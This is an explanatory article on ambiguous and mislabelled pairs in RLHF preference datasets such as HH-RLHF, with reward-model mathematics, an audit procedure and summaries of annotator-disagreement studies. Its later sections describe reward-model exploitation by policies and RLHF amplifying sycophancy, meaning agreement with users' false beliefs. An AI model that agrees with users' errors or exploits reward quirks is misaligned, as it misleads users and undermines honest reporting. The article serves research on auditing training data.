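# Ambiguous Entries in RLHF Preference Data: How They Misalign Reward Models and How to Audit for Them

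## Preference pairs, reward models and the HH-RLHF dataset

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person compares two responses to the same request and marks one as better. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons, train a second model to predict which response people would prefer, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well on those predictions. The method suits qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or usefulness, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

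RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows pretraining into instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format; preference tuning, where RLHF is the main method; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert notes that preference tuning uses noisier data than instruction tuning and often relies on a learned stand-in for the real goal.

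Part of that noise comes from ambiguous entries, in which the stated criteria do not settle which response is better. The two responses may be nearly alike, the request may not make clear what the user wanted, or one response may be kinder and the other more candid. The annotator marks one anyway, and the finished data does not distinguish that choice from one that every annotator would have made.

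### From two responses to a score

The pipeline starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version behind InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. They sampled four to nine responses to each prompt and had contractors rank them, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Each comparison is a preference pair, meaning a prompt with two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

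The next step is to train the reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To connect those numbers with the labels, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, spell out the assumption behind it: some hidden reward generates people's preferences, and the probability that they prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Write r for the reward model's score. Then:

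reward margin: m = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

P(chosen preferred) = sigmoid(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

loss on the pair = −ln sigmoid(m)

Training changes the reward model's parameters so as to make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible.

Suppose a partly trained reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The margin is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If further training widens the margin to 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Swapping the label at the original scores changes the margin to −0.8, the probability to 0.31 and the loss to 1.17. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin is one minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.31 for the original label and 0.69 for the swapped one,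 which pushes the scores in the opposite direction. In this example, a label that contradicts the model's current ordering therefore has more than twice the effect of one that confirms it, whether or not the annotator had a good reason for the choice.

A single score means nothing on its own, because adding ten points to both responses leaves the margin, the probability and the loss unchanged. The margin between two scores does carry information. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic compared predicted with actual preferences. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. A margin of 0.8 therefore corresponded to roughly a 69% chance that the higher-scoring response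 was preferred, at least on conversations similar to the training data.

In the last step, the developers train the policy, which is the language model. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with no human labeling. The algorithm maximizes the reward minus a penalty, β × ln(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_ref is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

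Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one model while scoring it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. From then on, the policy was gaining partly from peculiarities of that model's half of the data. An accident in the labels can therefore matter well beyond the pair in which it occurs.

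Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward with β × ln(π/π_ref) and minimizes the same loss over the policy. This makes training simpler and more stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). However, it also means that every label, sound or not, affects the policy directly.

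### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

Most audits of preference data have used one public dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless". *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2024) worked with 160,800 pairs and found that a reward model trained on the dataset still contradicted about a quarter of its labels. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) puts the helpful part at around 73% of the data. Its manual audit found only a small share of the chosen "harmless" responses acceptable.

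Bai and colleagues gathered the pairs in live conversations. A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two possible replies, picked one and continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For the helpful part, workers asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the *more* harmful reply. The reply they passed over then serves as the chosen one in training. Because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, the harmless conversations tend to get worse as they go on, and a worker several turns in may have had two bad replies to compare. A "chosen" reply in this part of the data is therefore less harmful than the alternative but may still be harmful.

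Anthropic deliberately gave the workers no definition of harm. Bai and colleagues wanted people to use their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful", and hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, so a few people's habits could have influenced a large part of the dataset. Bai and colleagues reviewed these workers and kept those whose conversations were varied and well written, but did not select them by the quality of their labels.

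The interface also let workers record how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers dropped every comparison at the weakest setting, which must have removed some near-ties. They treated every remaining comparison as a win of equal weight and included no ties. A comparison with a mild preference, one step above the cut-off, therefore counts as much in training as one where the worker found a reply plainly dangerous.

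The two parts also conflict. Bai and colleagues report that reward models trained mainly for one quality did much worse than chance at predicting the labels for the other. Training on a mixture of the two largely avoided this problem, and larger reward models handled it better. Still, the result shows how much a label can depend on which question the worker had in mind.

### What the agreement rates measure

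Anthropic's researchers later labelled some of the pairs themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor but suspect that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The sample had only about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone is about five points either way. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of labellers 77.3%. OpenAI had screened its training labellers, written detailed instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. That may explain much of the gap between the two companies, though they also used different prompts, and OpenAI compared labellers with one another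 rather than with researchers.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two annotators can disagree without either making a mistake, so the disagreement rates of 37% for Anthropic and 27% for OpenAI should not be read as the share of labels that are wrong. In the worked example, 69% of judgements favour the chosen response. Two annotators who judge that pair independently will agree if both pick the chosen response or both pick the other, which happens with probability 0.69² + 0.31², or about 57%. With a margin of 0.8, the model therefore predicts that they will disagree about 43% of the time.

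An auditor also cannot tell from the overall agreement rate whether annotators made mistakes or the pairs were ambiguous. Agreement of 63% would result if every pair had a right answer and each annotator missed it about a quarter of the time. It would also result if nobody made a mistake, about a quarter of the pairs had an obvious winner, and the rest were toss-ups. More careful labeling could correct many wrong labels in the first case, but it would correct almost nothing in the second because the toss-ups have no right answer.

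The second kind is probably common. InstructGPT's labellers judged responses to requests that other people had written, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller may have misread what the user wanted. The criteria can also change. OpenAI had its labellers put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A response that complied with a dangerous request could win under one instruction and lose under the other, even if both labellers followed their instructions. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, question whether a single scale can represent people's preferences. Preferences drift over time, and a reward model pools those of many crowdworkers into one function that may not describe any of them.

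High agreement would not prove the labels right either, since two workers can agree because both rewarded a reply for the same broken link. On the 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers' labels. Perhaps fitting many labels averages out some individual mistakes. The difference was small and the sample was poor, so this result at most hints that some of the disagreement was noise.

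### A pair about a flag

A reward model learns from individual preference pairs, which dataset-wide agreement rates don't describe. Revel and colleagues print one such pair from HH-RLHF in an appendix. In it, a user asks whether they can put bullet holes in the flag. The assistant asks whether they mean a real flag or a computer simulation, and when the user says it is a real one, the assistant blames a language barrier. The user explains that the flag is the Chinese one and asks whether they can go ahead or whether Biden, then the US president, will put them in jail. The assistant asks again whether they mean an actual piece of cloth, and the user confirms it.

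One reply begins with "Sure", then tells the user that anyone who wants to shoot a real flag will need to find another way to express themselves. The other apologizes and tells the user to stop asking questions about the United States government.

Neither reply answers the user's question, which was whether shooting at flags is legal, so they differ little in helpfulness. They are hardly easier to rank on harmlessness. The first reply gives permission in its opening word and seems to withdraw it by the end of the sentence, so whether it encourages shooting at flags depends on which half the reader believes. The second is curt and somewhat off topic, but it seems unlikely to harm anyone.

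The crowdworker's label probably favours the "Sure" reply, since it comes first and Revel and colleagues present the pair with the chosen reply first. The two texts are identical until the last turn, so the reward model can learn only from the difference between two short replies. It could learn that engaging with a request is better than refusing it, or that discouraging gunfire is good. It could also learn that replies should open with agreement, or that an apology is a bad sign. All of these lessons fit the label, as do others that no worker would think of. If the label were reversed, the model could learn to favour refusal whenever guns or governments come up. The worker may have had a good reason for the choice, but a single label does not record that reason.

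An auditor of preference data has to review pairs like this one to see whether the criteria settle the choice. If they do, the auditor can check the label against them. Otherwise, rather than correct the label, the auditor needs to find out what the reward model has learned from the pair and decide whether to keep the pair in the data.

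## Telling ambiguous entries from wrong ones

Auditors usually find both wrong labels and ambiguous pairs when a second annotator prefers the other response or a reward model scores it higher. If they treat every such pair as a mistake, they will overwrite labels that were never wrong, but if they attribute them all to differences of opinion, they will leave real mistakes in the training data.

Separating ambiguous pairs from mislabeled ones requires written criteria, because a label can only be wrong by some standard. For HH-RLHF the auditor has to supply them, since Anthropic let workers decide what counted as "harmful". The choice of criteria affects how many pairs count as ambiguous. For example, under a rule that the shorter of two equally correct answers is better, many pairs that would otherwise be a matter of taste have a right answer.

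### A sorting procedure

The auditor asks four questions about each pair to either clear it or put it in one of five classes. The auditor should not look at the label before the third question, because it is easy to justify a choice somebody has already made.

1. Can a reasonable reader take the request, or the annotators' instructions, in more than one way, and does the better response depend on the reading? If so, the pair is underspecified.
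2. Which response does each criterion favour, taken alone? If two criteria point in opposite directions and no rule ranks them, the pair is a conflict of values.
3. Does at least one criterion favour a response while none favours the other? Then the criteria settle the pair, and the auditor can check the label. If it marks the worse response as chosen, the pair is mislabelled.
4. If no criterion favours either response, do the two still differ in a way that readers care about, such as length, layout or humour? If they do, the pair is a matter of taste. Otherwise it is a near-tie.

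*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs on which annotators disagreed, including one where the request is underspecified. The user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a database program. In one response, the assistant gives a short speech introducing itself as a robust, scalable server. The other response shows the program's command prompt and waits for input. Someone who wanted to practise database commands would choose the command prompt, while someone who wanted role-play might choose the speech. Practising commands seems the more likely purpose, so the auditor has to decide how plausible a reading must be to count.

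*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) includes an HH-RLHF pair in which values conflict. The user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. The chosen reply turns to how belief in God can be good for the friend, while the rejected reply asks, "How do you want to persuade them?" The researchers had the language model GPT-4o compare the replies on one principle at a time. It rated the chosen reply better on balancing both sides and avoiding harm, and the rejected one better on helpfulness and obedience. Either label is defensible unless those principles are ranked.

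HelpSteer2, one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, includes a request for an algorithm that finds a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers instead. Because that response is incorrect, a label preferring it to one with a working method would be wrong even if every annotator had chosen it, as people who don't know any algebra might. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which approaches alignment through the philosophy of interpretation, treats labels that go against a clear consensus of principles as cases of misreading or ignoring the text. The sieve example suggests that labels can also be wrong because annotators understand a criterion but lack the knowledge to apply it.

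A pair can have a bad chosen response and still be labelled correctly. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to clean HH-RLHF, and they removed a pair whose chosen reply includes "I think you need to get a new mom." That reply is nasty, but the label is right if the rejected reply was worse.

Another pair from Zhang and colleagues answers a question about gold and silver necklaces in 53 words and in 356. The short response leaves the decision to personal preference, and the long one gives a numbered list of factors to consider. Which length is better is a matter of taste. The clearest near-ties are pairs whose two responses are identical. Liu and colleagues found 548 of these among about 76,000 training pairs.

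The pair about shooting at a flag is harder to classify. No criterion clearly favours either reply, but one is curter, and a reader who dislikes curt answers would have a reason to prefer the other. The pair is probably a near-tie, though one could reasonably call it a matter of taste. Asking the same annotator again a month later can help tell these apart. Someone who likes short answers will probably pick the short one again, whereas in a near-tie the second choice may well differ.

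### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who chose a response or declared a tie and recorded whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between the two responses' scores as the preference.

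A pair counted as diverging when annotators preferred different responses, unless every annotator saw a tie or had only a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Strong clashes, in which each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, made up 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. So in most of the MultiPref disagreements, at least one side had only a slight preference.

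To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 more pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
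| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. The samples were small, so chance could move any of these figures by several points. Verbosity is still the most common cause in both datasets, well ahead of refusals. Disputes about safety and how to refuse are common in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. The causes evidently depend on what users ask for, so an auditor of safety data should expect more conflicts of values than the HelpSteer2 column shows.

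Under the sorting procedure, most of the style disputes are matters of taste, and many of the refusal disputes are conflicts of values. Disputes over complexity fall between taste and underspecification, because the right technical level depends on who is asking, which the request may not reveal. Near-ties have no row of their own, partly because the counting rule excluded pairs on which nobody had a strong view.

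Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. Factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified requests influenced over 75% of the disagreements. The errors in the last row are faults in the responses, which one annotator noticed and another missed or forgave. Missing a fault can produce a mislabelled entry, but two people can also see the same small fault and disagree about how much it matters, so the 14% and 24% don't measure the share of wrong labels.

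The list also has no category for annotators who click the wrong button because they are tired. Such a mistake leaves no trace in the text of the pair, and because two responses nearly always differ in length or layout, a researcher looking for a sensible cause will usually find one. It is still plausible that carelessness is rare, since many of the pairs differ obviously in style, but the method cannot show this because it had little chance of detecting carelessness.

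The researchers agreed moderately on the causes. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The test was strict because the whole set of causes had to match. Auditors who sort pairs into classes will probably disagree fairly often too, and should have two people sort the same sample to find out how often.

### Consensus, conflict and indifference

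HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so finding disagreement between annotators requires collecting more labels. Buyl and colleagues instead compared its pairs with a list of principles to study alignment discretion, the freedom annotators have to decide which response is better when the principles conflict or give no guidance.

For any pair of responses, a principle can favour one, the other or neither. The pair is a consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, a conflict if at least two principles favour different responses, and a case of indifference if no principle favours either. The annotator has to decide which response is better in a conflict or a case of indifference, but not in a consensus, and the researchers call a label that goes against a consensus "arbitrary".

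They applied these definitions to 2,354 test pairs from the harmless part of HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither safety dataset has a complete list of the principles behind it, so they borrowed 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that collected principles from the public. GPT-4o judged each pair on each principle and could answer that neither response was better. The researchers swapped the order of the responses and dropped the few cases where this changed the answer.

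| | HH-RLHF, harmless part | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| Consensus pairs whose human label goes against the consensus | 28.9% | 14.4% |

The last row is a share of the consensus pairs only. Pairs whose label contradicts the consensus make up about 15% of all pairs in HH-RLHF (0.507 × 0.289) and 6% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Pairs showing conflict or indifference make up 49% and 61%, respectively. By this test, ambiguous entries outnumber apparently mislabelled ones by about three to one in HH-RLHF and ten to one in PKU-SafeRLHF.

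The 15% probably overstates the number of wrong labels. One principle out of 21 is enough for a consensus if the others favour neither response, and GPT-4o's judgement of that one principle may be mistaken. Buyl and colleagues also asked several language models which response was better overall. GPT-4o almost never disagreed with the HH-RLHF consensus, but that consensus was based on its own judgements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed in 9.3% of the consensus pairs where it had a preference, and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. Since capable models disagree with the supposed consensus that often, some of the human labels that contradict it are probably defensible.

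The conflict category is also broad. In one HH-RLHF pair, the user asks whether only "good Americans" should get technology jobs, so that Chinese spies cannot steal anything. The chosen reply calls the idea ridiculous, while the rejected one reassures the user that the country already has the best people. GPT-4o judged the chosen reply better on avoiding racism and respecting human rights but the rejected one less threatening, so the pair counts as a conflict. Most auditors would rank avoiding racism above a mild tone and consider the pair settled. In another pair, the user asks whether traffic rules apply equally to government officials, and both replies amount to "I think so". GPT-4o again found principles favoring each reply, though a human reader would probably see a near-tie.

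A different list of principles would change these shares. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would reduce indifference but increase conflict, and that more specific principles could increase indifference and reduce conflict. The list also cannot identify every class in the sorting procedure. Indifference covers both near-ties and matters of taste, and a request with two readings can fall into any of the three cases, depending on which reading GPT-4o adopted.

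### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when two annotators disagree, often they do not each have a preference. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The researchers looked for signs of this in two datasets of scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people scored a model's responses, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful a prompt was.

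They searched for similar items that the same person had scored and counted a gap of 15 points or more as a contradiction. They found contradictions in 136 of 683 PRISM cases (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms cases (35.7%). The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because the cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a gap could be correct. On the three pairs with equivalent prompts, 29% of the cases had a gap of more than 15 points and 17% had one of more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

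In PRISM, 44 of the contradictions were between scores for exactly the same prompt and response. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer with no opinion behind it, and put 25 of the 44 cases in that group. They classify another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. These proportions don't describe annotations in general, because the researchers selected the cases for their clashing scores. They also classified the cases by content, so a careless click on a political question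 could easily be classified as a constructed preference.

For an audit, non-attitudes belong with near-ties. Constructed preferences are more likely when values conflict, where one person may weigh balance against candour differently from week to week. Some of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues count as diverging preferences could therefore come from annotators who would also change their own answers. Showing annotators the same pairs again would separate these cases from stable differences between people, but it would not detect annotators who interpret the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may still label consistently.

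Inconsistent answers do not necessarily cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and filtering out the inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

How far these results apply to preference pairs is uncertain. Someone who scores a response 60 once and 75 later may still prefer it to the same alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their rates are not estimates for HH-RLHF, which lacks the repeated items needed to measure such rates.

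### Why estimates range from 3% to 73%

Several studies have estimated how much of HH-RLHF is ambiguous or noisy, and the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. Besides the studies above, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the program Cleanlab to look for suspect labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used votes from an ensemble of reward models.

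| Study | What counts as ambiguous or noisy | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revel and colleagues | A model labeller sees no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness | Pairs | 73% |
| Buyl and colleagues | Principles conflict, or none favours either response | Pairs, harmless part | 49% |
| Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flags the label as suspect | Single responses | 39% |
| Wang and colleagues | An ensemble of reward models sees little difference | Pairs | Roughly 20% |
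| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 splits two against two over four attempts | Pairs | 3% |

The figures differ mainly because the tests differ. Revel and colleagues used yes-or-no labels, so two harmful replies get the same label for harmlessness even if one is far worse. The pair can then count as indistinguishable even though most people would find the choice easy. The 73% therefore likely includes many pairs in which one reply meets the criteria better than the other.

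The 3% is too low for a different reason. Liu and colleagues called a pair "vague" only if GPT-4 chose each response exactly twice. If GPT-4 picks the first response with probability p, independently each time, the chance of an even split is 6p²(1 − p)². For a perfect toss-up (p = 0.5), that chance is only 37.5%, so the test misses most toss-ups. At p = 0.8, it falls to 15%. Since no pair has more than a 37.5% chance of being labeled vague, GPT-4's choice must have been partly random for at least 8% of the pairs to produce a result of 3%. The prompt also required GPT-4 to pick a response unless both were toxic or harmful, so it could not declare an ordinary tie.

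Pan and colleagues report that Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, half the number of samples, so each sample must be a single response. The flags could affect anywhere from 39% of pairs, if they always fell on both responses, to 78%, if they never did. Judging responses one at a time can also make a sound choice look like an error. When a worker chooses between two good answers, the rejected one may look mislabelled on its own.

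The same method gives a noise estimate of 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, while Buyl and colleagues find conflict or indifference in 61% of its pairs. The figures could both be right, because Pan and colleagues used ratings of how severe the harm in each response was in their experiments on that dataset. Two responses can both be rated accurately for severity and still leave an annotator with no good reason to prefer either.

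## What a reward model learns from an ambiguous pair

What a reward model learns from an ambiguous pair depends on how many labels the pair has and which features of the responses help predict those labels. Much of this follows from the Bradley–Terry loss.

### The best margin for a split vote

Suppose many annotators judge the same two responses, A and B, and a share p of them choose A. Let m be A's score minus B's. The average loss over all their labels is

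L(m) = −p × ln sigmoid(m) − (1 − p) × ln sigmoid(−m)

The slope of this function is sigmoid(m) − p. It is negative when sigmoid(m) is below p and positive when it is above, so the loss has a single minimum where the two are equal:

m = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Share choosing A | Best margin | Average loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.33 |
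| 100% | None; the loss keeps falling | Approaches 0 |

When annotators split evenly, the reward model does best by scoring the two responses equally, which is correct for a near-tie. Equal scores are also acceptable when the choice is a matter of taste, although they don't distinguish indifferent annotators from those with strong, opposing preferences. Ambiguity would therefore do little damage if every pair had many labels and training used them all.

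Developers who collect several labels per pair usually keep only the majority's choice. If three out of four annotators choose A, the margin that best fits their labels is 1.10. After the majority vote, the pair looks as if everyone had agreed, so a larger margin always fits better.

### One label per pair

Each pair in HH-RLHF has one label, so p is 1 no matter how many people would have chosen the other response. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. Developers can limit the margins by stopping training early or penalizing large scores, but they can't tell from a single label how large the margin should be.

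A large reward model can widen the margin by memorizing the pair, associating its label with wording that occurs nowhere else. If the label was random, the model's training accuracy then overstates how well it predicts preferences, and the scores of similar responses shift in an arbitrary direction. Over many pairs, these shifts should partly cancel because their directions vary at random.

It is hard to measure how often a reward model memorizes ambiguous pairs. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tracked the loss on each pair over several passes through the data. On one group of pairs, the loss fluctuated and the predictions stayed close to chance, so the model had evidently not memorized them. In many of these pairs, people also found it hard to tell the two responses apart. But the group was selected for its fluctuating loss and near-chance predictions, so an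 ambiguous pair that the model had memorized would have been classed as sound.

Memorizing thousands of separate exceptions is also an inefficient way to reduce the loss. If the chosen responses share a feature, the model can reduce the loss on all of them at once by rewarding that feature.

### How eloquence earns a reward

Take 400 pairs in which both responses are equally harmless, harmlessness being the target feature, but one is more eloquent. Annotators chose the more eloquent response in 240 of them, or 60%. Suppose the score is a weighted sum:

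r = a × harmlessness + w × eloquence

Eloquence is 1 for the more eloquent response and 0 for the other. Harmlessness cancels out of the margin, which is +w in the 240 pairs where the more eloquent response was chosen and −w in the other 160. The total loss is −240 × ln sigmoid(w) − 160 × ln sigmoid(−w). This is proportional to the split-vote loss with p = 0.6, so the best weight is ln 1.5, or 0.41. The optimum is finite, even though each pair has only one label, because the more eloquent response is chosen in some pairs and rejected in others.

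The reward model then applies this weight to every response it scores, not just those in the 400 pairs. On any prompt, the policy can gain 0.41 by writing more eloquently, even where no annotator would have chosen a response for its style. A more eloquent but slightly more harmful response will also score higher if the harm lowers its reward by less than 0.41.

How far the policy moves depends on β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. The policy that best balances reward against that penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β). This multiplies the odds of an eloquent response by 1.5^(1/β), so a small β greatly amplifies a mild tilt in the labels. If the starting model writes eloquently half the time, the trained policy does so 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

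This calculation needs several assumptions, and real data will violate some of them.

- The weight is the same on every prompt. A neural reward model could instead learn that eloquence matters only when two responses are equally harmless, and the effect would then stay mostly within such comparisons.
- The rest of the data does not affect the weight. If it included another 400 equally harmless pairs in which annotators chose the eloquent response exactly half the time, the weight would fall to ln(440/360), or 0.20.
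- The model does not memorize the pairs, and no other feature predicts the labels better. If the eloquent responses are also longer, the labels may fit a preference for length just as well.
- The policy can change its eloquence without changing anything else that the reward model scores.

If 60% of people do prefer the more eloquent of two equally harmless answers, the reward model has learned a real preference from these pairs. Eloquence is a spoiler feature only because the data were meant to teach harmlessness, and it does damage on prompts where the policy gives up harmlessness for eloquence. Revel and colleagues have measured spoiler features in an actual reward model.

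With 400 pairs, the standard error of the weight is about 0.10, so chance alone would rarely produce a weight of 0.41. Chance matters more when a feature is rarer. If only 20 pairs differ in a feature that nobody has a preference about, and their labels are fair coin flips, the split will be 12 to 8 or more uneven about half the time. The feature then gets a weight of at least 0.41 in one direction or the other.

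More data would fix that accident but not the tilt towards eloquence. With 40,000 pairs and the same 60% share, the weight on eloquence is still 0.41, though its standard error shrinks to 0.01. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result for policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. It identifies two ways for an irrelevant feature to gain weight. The feature may be more common in chosen responses, as eloquence is in the example, or it may accompany the target feature and pick up some of its predictive power. Both effects depend on the source of the data rather than the amount.

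One remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in style, and to label them each way equally often. On such a pair, the slope of the loss is sigmoid(m) − 0.5, where m is the model's margin between the two responses, so training shrinks any margin created by style and leaves a zero margin unchanged. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small language model that recommended one of two hotels. Seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, were positively correlated with quality in the training data and negatively correlated with it in the test data. The model chose the better hotel 74.6% of the time after training with 500 random ties, and 92.1% of the time after training with the 500 ties on which its margins had been largest. In a second task, where the safe response usually contained more emojis in training and fewer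 in the test, the corresponding figures were 59.3% and 68.4%.

The harm from near-ties therefore comes from labels skewed towards some feature. With balanced labels, near-ties can even correct a reward model. In these experiments the researchers built the ties and balanced the labels themselves, but annotators who fall back on style when the criteria don't decide between two responses will produce skewed labels.

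### Agreeing with the user

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes a similar mechanism for a more troubling feature, agreement with a user's false belief. Only pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them can create a reward gap between agreeing and correcting. The paper averages the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) over these pairs, where p is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing response. If people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing responses receive a higher average reward exactly when the mean log-odds is positive.

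A reward model can learn to favour correcting the user even when agreement wins most of the comparisons. Suppose an agreeing response gets 55% of the votes against each of nine corrections but only 5% against a tenth. The log-odds are 0.20 nine times and −2.94 once, which averages to −0.11, so the one clear pair outweighs the nine ambiguous ones and the model favours correction. This happens only if the data record how lopsided the vote on the clear pair was, and a single label per pair doesn't show that.

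Shapira and colleagues tested how often current reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the kept answers endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This supports the claim that a reward model's preference for agreement affects behaviour. The experiment did not examine the preference data behind those reward models, so the claim that the preference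 comes from the labels still rests on the theory.

### Pooling annotators who use different criteria

When annotators apply different criteria, pooling their labels can produce a ranking of responses that most of the annotators would reject.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the question the annotator was answering. The paper proves that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that here is the average probability that an annotator prefers the response to one of the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a penalty on large scores to guarantee that the loss has a minimum.

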